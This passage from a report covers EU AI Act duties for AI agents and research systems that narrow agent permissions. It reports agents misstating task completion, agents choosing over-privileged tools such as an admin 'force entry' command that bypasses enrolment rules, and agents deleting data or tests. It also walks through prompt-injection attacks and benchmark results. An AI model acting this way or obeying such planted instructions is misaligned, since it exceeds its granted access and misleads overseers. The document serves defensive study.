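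Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would also assess linked agents as a whole. Suppose a recruitment company uses one agent to extract facts from CVs, another to score them and a third to draft a shortlist. The extraction agent might look like a harmless clerical tool by itself, but its output affects the decision about each applicant, so the Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system. The draft explicitly applies this approach to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. An agent can stay outside the high-risk system if it is separable and its output doesn't affect the decision. An agent that only books rooms for interviews a person has already arranged might qualify.

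This rule and Parisel's method both stop designers from making a system look safer by splitting it into parts. Parisel traces what one agent can write and another can read, while the Commission considers whether the agents together serve a listed purpose. Two coding agents that could jointly wipe a company's records would concern Parisel but fall outside the Commission's rule.

The European Commission's position on marketing has the widest commercial effect. The Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service won't help if the advertisements show the agent sorting job applications. Many general office agents face this problem because their appeal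 is that they do whatever the user asks. Nannini and colleagues advise providers that want to stay outside the high-risk class to exclude employment, credit and healthcare uses technically as well as in the contract.

A deployer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose, and under Article 25 the deployer then takes on the provider's duties. A personnel manager who starts using a general assistant to rank job applicants could therefore make the employer a provider, even if the assistant's permissions stay the same.

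### Dates and missing guidance

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. It also set 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk duties for Annex I products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

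One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a high-risk system complies with a requirement if it meets the corresponding harmonised standard, a specification that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others, including the cybersecurity standard, which would be most relevant to permissions.

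Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation on its draft guidelines to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. In April, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had issued no guidance on agents, and that its help desk described its own thinking on the subject as "only preliminary". The passage on linked agents in the May draft adds a little, but it covers only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

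Some agents already in use may be exempt from the new duties for a while. According to the draft guidelines, if a high-risk system outside the public sector was placed on the market before a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the original text), the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Companies with older recruitment agents will have to consider whether a new tool counts as a significant change in design.

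### What the high-risk duties mean for permissions

The articles below are worded generally enough to cover both an X-ray classifier and an agent, and none of them lists permitted tools. Most of what follows is therefore inference from the text.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life and covers health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include uses that result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other AI systems. Plausible examples are an applicant who hides instructions in a CV and another agent that passes those instructions on. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider of an agent must specify which actions the agent can take on its own, which need a person's confirmation, and what triggers escalation. Each permission adds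 something the agent could do wrong, so an unnecessary permission gives the provider more risks to analyse and control without any benefit.

Article 12 concerns logging. For a simple classifier, a record of inputs and outputs may be enough, but an agent's log has to show which tools it called, what data came back and why it changed its plan. Nannini and colleagues want the log to separate actions the user started from actions the agent started. This is difficult when the agent uses borrowed credentials, so a high-risk agent should probably have its own identity. The log also has to record what happened in the system itself, because the agent's account of its work can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a red-teaming study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. For the same reason, the agent should have no permission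 to edit the log. More detailed logs also store more personal data, which EU data protection law requires companies to minimise.

Article 14 comes closest to matching controls to stakes. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. An overseer can reverse a score by ignoring it, but an agent may already have acted, for example by sending rejection letters. If nobody can reverse an action, an overseer can override it only beforehand, which suggests either withholding the agent's permission to take it or holding it for approval.

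However, Article 14 does not require approval of every action. Nannini and colleagues read it as requiring approval beforehand only where the provider's risk analysis finds that the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. They also think that "all financial actions require approval" is too crude a rule, since it treats a small routine payment like a large transfer that might breach sanctions. While an action awaits approval, they would let the agent continue with steps that don't depend on it, so that waiting causes less delay and companies have less reason to cut back on oversight. All of this works only if approvers pay enough attention, and whether they do is an empirical question that can't be settled from the wording of Article 14. The paper cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures nobody in that position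 could have prevented.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*). They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or performance, a description that fits prompt injection well. Nannini and colleagues base their main argument about permissions on Article 15.

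According to INNOQ's *Article 26*, deployers' main duties under that article are to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, train staff, keep logs for at least six months and notify the provider of risks. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The duty to follow instructions could greatly affect permissions. If the instructions for a recruitment agent specify read-only access to the applicant database, a deployer that grants write access breaches them. The deployer may also become the provider if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose.

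### Enforcing privileges outside the model

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider cannot meet Article 15 just by instructing the model not to do certain things. If a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) includes "do not delete files", the model may still not comply. In their view, the restriction has to be in the software between the model and the outside world, so that the model has no tool for deleting files. They report that the draft cybersecurity standard uses the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not to send or delete them.

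They derive several requirements from this. The agent must not be able to do anything the person making the request couldn't do, which would prevent it from becoming a confused deputy. Permissions should be specific to each type of action and shrink when the agent reads untrusted material. Open-ended powers, such as running arbitrary code, need separate limits. They would also issue credentials just before each action, for that action alone.

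David C and Christodorescu and colleagues recommend the same engineering approach on other grounds, but it is less certain that the law requires it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security and doesn't mention where a provider should enforce permissions. A provider could argue that a well-trained model with good monitoring is appropriate for a low-value task. That argument would be hard to defend for an agent with serious powers, given the evidence that prompt injection sometimes succeeds, but no court has yet considered it.

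Enforcement outside the model also solves less than the paper sometimes suggests. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences don't stop agents from doing harm with permissions they properly hold, and present outside enforcement as the answer. It does stop an agent from using tools it doesn't need. But an agent whose job is to reject applicants must be able to reject them, and blocking every other action won't prevent an unfair rejection.

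### Agents whose behaviour drifts

A high-risk system's behaviour must stay within the limits its provider assessed. This is difficult for an agent that keeps memories between sessions or finds new ways to combine its tools, because its behaviour can change without anyone altering the software. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift, and claim that a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if it cannot trace the agent's drift.

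An agent can choose among documented tools, learn from the current conversation and look things up without needing a new assessment, if the provider foresaw and tested these behaviours. An agent that retrains itself on users' data may need one. The hardest case is an agent that gradually moves beyond its documented uses, or develops ways to avoid oversight, with no single event marking the change. If the provider can't distinguish this from ordinary variation, it can't show that the system on the market is still the one it assessed.

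Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute, because it applies only when the drift is untraceable. But the paper called it "the current legal position", which was premature in April because the Annex III duties did not yet apply. After the amendment, it describes a problem that providers will have to solve by December 2027. Even then, the requirement may exclude many agents. Nannini and colleagues think the evaluation methods a provider would need for multi-agent systems have not yet been published.

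Their remedy is to save versions of the agent's tool list, memory and policies at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. Cutting permissions would help too. They point out that an agent with *k* tools can take up to

$$k^n$$

different paths through a task of *n* steps. Ten tools and six steps allow a million paths, whereas four tools allow 4,096. The Act doesn't require a provider to test every path, but the smaller agent is much easier to describe and monitor. A fixed tool list matters for the same reason. If an agent can find and connect to new tools while running, the provider's assessment covers a set of tools that the agent may no longer be using.

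### Where legal class and access diverge

Nannini and colleagues map common types of agent to the laws that apply to them. The table combines their classifications with the Commission's draft, on the assumption that each agent does only the job described.

| Agent | What its access allows | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Changing or deleting a live customer database | Usually not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list software development |
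| CV-screening agent | Reading applications and returning a ranking | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Invoice agent | Paying suppliers | Usually not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list bill payment |
| Credit agent for individuals | Reading financial records | High-risk | Annex III lists individuals' creditworthiness |
| Credit agent for companies | Reading financial records | Not high-risk | The listed use covers only people |
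| Diagnostic agent | Reading patients' notes | High-risk if a medical device | Annex I covers devices that need independent assessment |

The coding agent could destroy every customer's records with one command, but its provider may have only transparency duties under the Act, while the provider of the CV-screening agent, which can't change anything, must meet all the high-risk requirements. The two credit agents might even use the same model, tools and type of data.

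Other EU laws cover part of the difference. Data protection law applies if the database contains personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software with a network connection, though it may not reach an agent sold purely as an online service. Its main requirements start in December 2027. The revised Product Liability Directive may make the producer pay after an accident. But Nannini and colleagues identify a gap between these laws. The Cyber Resilience Act covers unauthorised access and manipulation, but doesn't require an agent to be harmless in normal operation. A coding agent that deletes the database because it misjudged a cleanup task has overreached without breaching security, and its provider may not have been legally required to guard against this beforehand.

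Access can be a legal criterion too, as the Spanish data protection authority showed in February 2026 when it published 71 pages of guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the authority adopted a version of Meta's Rule of Two in which the third property is autonomous action that affects people. This version applies to personal data whatever the agent's class under the AI Act.

### The case for classifying by purpose

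The Act has good reason to put a CV-screening agent in a higher class than an agent with access to a production database. An agent can influence an employer's decision to reject an applicant without any power to write, send or delete. A rating based on permissions would therefore place the CV-screening agent near the bottom and miss the harm to the applicant, unless the rater paid close attention to people outside the company. The applicant will probably never see the ranking and has no say in how the employer configures the agent. The owner of a production database, by contrast, has strong reasons of its own to protect it, although its customers also suffer if the database fails.

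A provider can also know a system's purpose in advance. Permissions vary between customers and may change within hours, so a risk class based on them would be unstable, and a provider couldn't complete its assessment before a sale. The European Commission defends the short, exhaustive list as proportionate because it spares most systems, even in the eight sensitive areas, from the full requirements. A rule that made every agent with write access high-risk would include a large share of ordinary programming tools. The Commission must review the Annex III uses every year and can add to them if the list proves too narrow.

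These are good reasons for a legislature to regulate by purpose, but they don't justify leaving a coding agent's permissions broad because the law doesn't call it high-risk. The class sets the minimum duties, and the deployer's own rating may justify much tighter limits. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to inventory the agent's external actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. A rater makes nearly the same list to judge the stakes. The purpose for which people actually use the agent also belongs on the list, and someone needs to check it even when the permissions stay the same, because a team can start asking its general assistant which applicants to interview without requesting any new access.

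## Cutting permissions down to the task

The easiest way to lower an agent's stakes is usually to remove access its task doesn't need, which is often a lot. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through an MCP server. If the user signs in with GitHub's older type of access token and the broad "repo" scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository alone.

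Excess permissions made possible the GitHub attack that Willison described, in which a stranger's issue led an agent to publish private code. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented it. But the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build (the automatic process that compiles and tests the code), which requires write access. An assistant with permissions for both tasks has more access than it needs for the summary.

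### Five places to narrow access

A deployer can narrow an agent's access at five levels. The table applies them to the two tasks.

| Level | Summarising open issues | Fixing the failing build |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | List issues, read an issue | Read logs and code, commit a change |
| Whether this step may call a tool | Either tool, at any step | Commit only after finding the fault |
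| Arguments of the call | This repository | This repository, on a new branch |
| Data that comes back | Open issues and their comments | The failed build's log and the files it names |
| What a sub-agent inherits | The tool for reading an issue | The log, but no commit tool |

Hiding unneeded tools is the easiest step, and it also helps with agents that pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. It isn't enough, because a visible tool may still accept any argument. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are used to build agents. By default, all three control which tools an agent has. According to the audit, agent frameworks then treat access to a tool as permission for each call, without checking the call's arguments. An agent allowed to refund one customer could therefore refund another,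 unless the developer or the payment service adds a check.

Permissions that ignore a tool's arguments also give agents too much access on a personal computer. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user clicks "Always Allow" for a file search in a sales project. The host saves the approval for the tool but not the folder, so the agent can now search the whole home directory without asking. If one tool can both list and delete files, approving it for listing also allows deletion.

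Limiting a tool to certain steps gives partial protection. The assistant doesn't need write access while it reads the build log, and withholding that access prevents an instruction in the log from exploiting it immediately. But the instruction stays in the model's input and may take effect once the assistant gets write access. The data a tool returns also needs its own limit, because revoking a token doesn't remove what the agent has already read.

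When an agent starts a sub-agent to handle part of its task, the sub-agent should receive no more authority than its parent has, and usually much less. If the assistant gives a sub-agent a long build log to diagnose, the sub-agent doesn't need permission to change code.

### Borrowed accounts and short-lived tokens

If the host's checks fail, the agent's credentials determine how much damage it can do. An assistant that signs in as its user inherits everything the account can do, including access the user never uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis that found cloud identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8 per cent had more privileges than they needed. Unused access does little harm while its owner has forgotten about it, but an agent can list it all in seconds and try it, whether it is improvising or following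 a planted instruction.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and permissions. The owner can then tell from the logs what the agent did, and can revoke its access without locking out the user. But sharing one agent among several people creates a new confused deputy. If a company's assistant can open every repository, a junior employee may be able to use it to read code that the employee's own account can't open. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends sending both the agent's identity and the original user's details with each call, because otherwise the services behind the tools can't apply that user's limits. It is safest to let the agent do only what the user's permissions, its own permissions and the task all allow.

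Most online services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on an account without learning its password. The user approves a list of scopes, such as "read calendar", and the application receives a token. Usually anyone who holds the token can use it, and what the holder can do depends on its scopes, the services that accept it and its lifetime. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes extensions that tie a token to a particular service and record that one party is acting for another.

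GitHub already offers much of what the example needs. A fine-grained token can restrict the assistant to reading one repository. A GitHub App, which is an application with its own identity, can get tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The host could give the assistant a read-only token for the summary, discard that token afterward, and get one with write access when the user asks for the build fix.

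Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent one fixed set of credentials covering every task its role might involve. A deployer who switches to separate tokens for each task has to find all the old credentials first, because an old token in a settings file would still give the agent its old access. Short lifetimes make a stolen token less useful, but an attacker may need only a few seconds to copy private code.

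Someone or something still has to decide which token or rules a particular request should get. Researchers have built several systems to automate that decision, and the systems differ mainly in who or what writes the policy.

### Rules that a model writes for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) developed Progent, a system that uses a language model to write the policy. The model takes the user's request and the available tools, then produces rules about tool names and arguments. For the issue summary, a suitable rule would let the assistant read issues in the repository the user named. An ordinary program checks every call against the rules before the call runs and blocks anything they don't allow. The agent then receives an error that explains the refusal, so it can try another approach.

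The build fix shows why permissions sometimes have to change during a task. At first, nobody may know which file is at fault, so the assistant starts with permission only to read the log. Once the log identifies the file, the assistant needs permission to edit it. But an attacker who can write to the log can also use it to ask for wider permissions.

Progent deals with this by comparing policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. The model may propose a new policy *P′*, but it takes effect automatically only if

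$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any other change is an expansion and requires approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. Editing the faulty file would be an expansion. Restricting an existing permission to edit from the whole repository to that file would not.

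Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, again with little change in task completion. Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person approving expansions would have had few to review.

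These results are limited evidence about the policy comparison, because the main tests approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the comparison never stopped one. Most of the protection came from the initial policies the model wrote, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent without any updates. When a reviewer checked the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject malicious recipients, and few deployers can count on having one.

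*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could cause Progent's updates to relax its rules. Shi and colleagues tried such attacks, including text telling the model to allow every tool. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even with automatic approval.

Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposed a related system, Conseca, which also generates a policy for each task. Such a policy might allow the agent to send an email when the user has asked it to update a colleague, but not when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. According to Shi and colleagues, Conseca relies on a model to generate the policy and has no deterministic check like Progent's on whether a change widens access. They didn't run the two systems against each other, so their comparison doesn't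 show which one stops more attacks or completes more tasks.

### Choosing among a service's own scopes

A model can also choose too much access when no attacker is involved. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes that choice away from the model. It starts with a service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that permit each operation. It places scope A below scope B in a hierarchy if B permits everything A does. Scope names are a poor guide to this hierarchy. In Outlook, "Mail.Read" looks like a smaller version of "Mail.ReadWrite", but the operations they permit don't fit that pattern.

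Several scopes may permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37. When the agent submits its plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it. In mathematical terms, it minimises

$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v$$

where *x* is 1 for a scope the system selects and 0 otherwise, and every planned call must have at least one selected scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. The user then approves the result once, for the session or permanently, or refuses it. MiniScope checks each later call and keeps the real credentials away from the agent.

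Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request full access to the mailbox, which should make the user suspicious. MiniScope can't detect an attack that stays within a scope the user has already granted, such as one that sends the reply to someone else.

Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permissions were, not attack success or task completion. Given the same job, proprietary language models found the minimal set of permissions 70 to 83 per cent of the time and open models 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

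They also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes permitting 50 operations, but its advertised actions required only scopes permitting 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the connector offered only reading. These were the settings in December 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

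MiniScope can't request a scope the service doesn't offer. If the only scope that covered issues in a private repository were GitHub's old "repo" scope, the minimal permission would still include the 16 writing tools. There may also be no single minimum, because two scopes can each permit something the other doesn't. For example, one might allow reading issues in every repository, while another allows reading and writing issues in a single repository. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Counting the operations each scope permits will pick one, but it gives reading a file and deleting it equal weight, so the deployer's rating of the stakes is a better way to choose.

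### Filtering tools at each step

AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can use as it works. Before deployment, AgenTRIM builds an inventory of the agent's tools by reading the agent's code and running the agent to see which tools it calls. A model then labels each tool low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk, though the deployer can change the labels.

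At each step, the agent proposes calls. If they all use reading tools, it keeps every reading tool. If they all use writing tools, it gets only those tools. If it proposes a mixture, it gets the reading tools and has to request the writing calls again later. A second model judges each writing call from a short summary of the task's progress, without seeing the agent's reasoning. But the summary draws partly on what the tools returned, so planted text might still influence the judge.

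With AgenTRIM, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 24.3 to 2.3 per cent. Task completion rose from 71.1 to 77.1 per cent, which is unusual for a security control. The progress summary probably caused the rise, since agents often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly. Removing the summary reduced completion significantly. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

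Most of the remaining attacks were instructions to visit a website. AgenTRIM allowed this because it needed only a reading tool, and these attacks succeeded about half the time. The GitHub assistant would have the same weakness because, with the default labels, it would keep all its reading tools, including any that open private repositories, while summarising issues. An attacker could get the assistant to read private code, and the defence would depend on the judge blocking its publication. The deployer could label private reads high-risk, but when Betser and colleagues labelled every tool that way, task completion dropped substantially.

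Progent's attack success rate of 1.0 per cent and AgenTRIM's 2.3 per cent are not directly comparable, because the test set-ups clearly differed. Both teams used AgentDojo and the same version of GPT-4o, yet attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time in one set of tests and 24.3 per cent in the other. GPT-4o is also several generations old. In Progent's tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence succeeded only 6.8 per cent of the time, which Progent reduced to 0.5. A deployer with a newer model might therefore see a smaller absolute benefit than the GPT-4o results suggest.

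### Deriving permission from the request

OAuth scopes usually permit a type of action, such as making transfers, but a user normally wants one particular transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes can't solve this, because amounts and recipients have too many possible values and some depend on information the agent finds during the task. The paper's system, PAuth, derives the permission from the wording of the request.

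Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if they owe Citi more than $1,000. The user signs the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. At each bank, a model translates the request into a simple program, and ordinary software extracts the calls that bank should expect. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure. When the agent asks Chase to pay $300, Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides $1,200 by four and accepts the call. If the agent asks for $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user.

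The models that translate the request receive no web pages or emails, so an injection in either can't influence the policy. If a model can't produce a valid program, the server treats every call as unexpected and refers it to the user. Errors are therefore more likely to cause extra prompts for the user than to let an attack through.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on a benchmark they built on top of AgentDojo. PAuth accepted the calls for all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, in which the benchmark changed a value, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. Blocking a call means the server asks the user to approve it, so the protection still depends on the user refusing. The benchmark measures whether servers accept the right calls, not how many attacks succeed or how many tasks a working agent completes.

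PAuth suits the issue summary better than the build fix. GitHub could work out which read calls to expect from a request to summarise open issues in a named repository. It couldn't predict the code the assistant would write to repair the build, because PAuth treats a model's output as a value no server can check in advance, so the user would have to approve the change. Approving one commit may be sensible, but approving ten attempts at a repair would become tiresome. Each service must also install PAuth, and every participating service can read the whole request, which may include things the user would rather tell only the agent.

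### Making access expensive

Parkinson and colleagues published their proposal, elastic least privilege, in October 2026. The owner gives the agent a small permanent set of permissions and a wider limit within which it can borrow more. Each loan expires automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. The organisation also forbids certain permissions and combinations regardless of how much budget remains. Software outside the model enforces these rules when issuing credentials.

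The cost per minute is

$$\rho = s\sum_g h_g w_g$$

where *w* is the power of each borrowed permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to combining all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It is 1.5 when one property is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any permission that would add the third.

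In one worked example, the assistant fixes a build in a public repository. Read access costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. The assistant holds read access for six minutes, then adds write access for another six at a slightly higher price, and then gives up both. This costs 93 units, whereas borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would cost 240. The assistant can see the prices in advance, so it could in principle choose the cheaper plan.

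In the same example, an attacker plants an issue that makes the assistant request access to one private repository after another. Eight requests succeed before the assistant would exceed the budget. The owner then receives a single request for 22 more repositories, which should look strange when the task is to summarize an issue. The assistant also tries to publish through a pull request, but the system refuses because the session would then have all three properties. Those properties last for the whole session, so the assistant still can't publish after giving up access to private code.

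The refusal to publish prevented the theft, while the budget limited how much private code the assistant held and for how long. The prices matter less for security than their place in the proposal suggests. Parkinson and colleagues chose the values to illustrate the idea and ran a short simulation rather than an experiment, so they have no results for attack success or task completion. Their paper leaves open whether agents respond to visible prices, and *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) addresses a closely related question.

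### When the task doesn't fit the policy

The request "fix the build" doesn't specify what an agent should be permitted to change. The repair might involve editing a source file, updating a dependency, changing the build settings or correcting a test. The agent could also make the build pass by deleting the failing test. A policy that allows changes only to source files may block the proper repair, while one that allows changes anywhere in the repository also lets the agent delete the test. Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous and suggest that the agent restate its interpretation for the user to confirm. This helps when the user knows what they want done, but a user with a broken build may be asking because they don't know.

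A request may also contain an attacker's words, because users paste in text from elsewhere. Progent assumes that the user's initial request is harmless, while PAuth expects the user to review it carefully before submitting it. If a user copies a stranger's issue and asks the assistant to "do what this says", the model may write rules that permit whatever the stranger wanted. MiniScope treats pasted text as untrusted, but it still depends on the user noticing that the resulting permissions are too wide. A safer host would separate pasted text from the user's own instructions when deriving the policy, though someone would still have to decide which parts of the text the user meant to endorse.

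Even a perfect policy leaves an attacker with whatever access the task needs. The build fix requires permission to edit code, so a planted instruction could cause the assistant to insert a security flaw in the file it is repairing. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the minimum privileges for the task, so a person or a tool still has to inspect the change.

Narrow scopes also fail if the agent has another route to the same resource. If a coding assistant has a command line and the computer's own Git program is already signed in as the user, the assistant can push code to any repository the user can write to, even if its GitHub tools don't allow it. Progent can miss such routes when it runs as a proxy, because calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through it.

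Agents that operate a whole computer through the screen make this problem worse. Progent's rules can't determine what a click does, and Zhu and colleagues leave computer-use agents to future work. A deployer can still limit such an agent by giving it a separate account with few permissions, signing it in only to the services it needs, and running it in a sandbox. These limits are coarser than a rule about one repository, but they apply wherever the agent clicks.

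### The cost of refusing too much

A policy that refuses necessary calls makes the agent less useful even when nobody attacks it. Betser and colleagues' tests included a simple defence in which a model picks the tools for a task at the start and removes the others. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 24.3 to 4.6 per cent, but also reduced ordinary task completion from 71.1 to 62.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues say the method is weak because it ignores the arguments of a call, so it must either allow a tool completely or remove it.

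Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks and ten of them contain an attack. If the benchmark's rates held, this defence would prevent about two successful attacks and cause roughly 830 additional tasks to fail. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more harm than about 400 failed tasks. That could easily be true of an agent with access to customers' bank accounts, but probably not of one that tidies meeting notes. The real frequency of attacks is uncertain and may change quickly once criminals notice an agent, so the calculation mainly shows how much the defence's value depends on the stakes.

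Refusals can also weaken security. A user who has to step in on every second task may replace a narrow token with a broad one and never change it back. The agent may respond to an error by trying a more powerful tool. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists broken functionality and complicated workflows among the drawbacks of detailed policies and narrow scopes. In the elastic system, an attacker could cause refusals by making the agent use up its budget.

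Deployers should measure false refusals as well as blocked attacks. For each refusal in the logs, they can check whether the user's task needed the call and which limit stopped it. If the assistant often fails to repair builds because it can't edit the build settings, the owner can add that permission to build tasks only. The issue-summary task doesn't need that permission and can keep only its two reading tools.

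## Agents that choose more access than they need

Even after a deployer trims an agent's permissions, the agent may have two tools that do the same job. A university's assistant might be able to enrol a student through either the adviser's form or an administrator's command that skips the usual checks. It has the command because another task requires it. An externally enforced policy limits which tools the agent may call, but the agent chooses among the permitted ones.

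Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied over-privileged tool selection, which they define as using a more powerful tool before ruling out a weaker one that would be enough. They tested agents built on eleven models in ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Six of the eleven made an over-privileged choice in more than 30 per cent of scenarios.

### Six tools for one job

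Each scenario has a user request and six simulated tools, three standard and three powerful. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a powerful one. Two models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases. The tool descriptions avoid words like "dangerous" and "recommended", which would reveal which tool to choose.

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error that has nothing to do with permissions, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work immediately. The agent has five turns. If *U* is the set of sufficient tools the agent hasn't yet ruled out and *p(t)* is the privilege of tool *t*, then choosing tool *h* is over-privileged when

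$$\exists\, \ell \in U : p(\ell) < p(h)$$

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B tried the adviser's tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called an administrator's "force entry" tool, which bypassed the enrolment rules. It never tried the two other standard tools it had.

### What temporary failures do

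Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of over-privileged selection, 2.6 per cent, and Qwen3-8B the highest, 64.9 per cent. Much of the over-privileged selection happened because standard tools had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026, and also ran some scenarios without the failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1 per cent of scenarios when there were no failures, and made an over-privileged choice in 56.6 per cent when there were.

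These rates probably overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary work, since standard tools rarely all fail on the first attempt. They also understate it in one way, because the scoring treats a standard tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it, even though a retry would have worked. By this definition, Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0 per cent of scenarios in the October study, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 per cent.

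A good score on this benchmark also doesn't guarantee restraint elsewhere. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a library of "skills", written instructions for a type of task, and asked them to pick one for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 40.3 per cent of the time, nearly always by picking a skill with more privilege than necessary. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 failed 35.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 51.2 per cent. Across all ten models, failure rates were between 3.3 and 16.7 per cent when the request made the necessary authority clear, and between 75.3 and 87.3 per cent when the wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed.

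Both benchmarks assume that one option clearly grants the least access, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found no unique minimum for about 30 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services.

### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. Yang and colleagues told agents to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same privilege level before seeking more access. They found that this helped, but less as failures accumulated.

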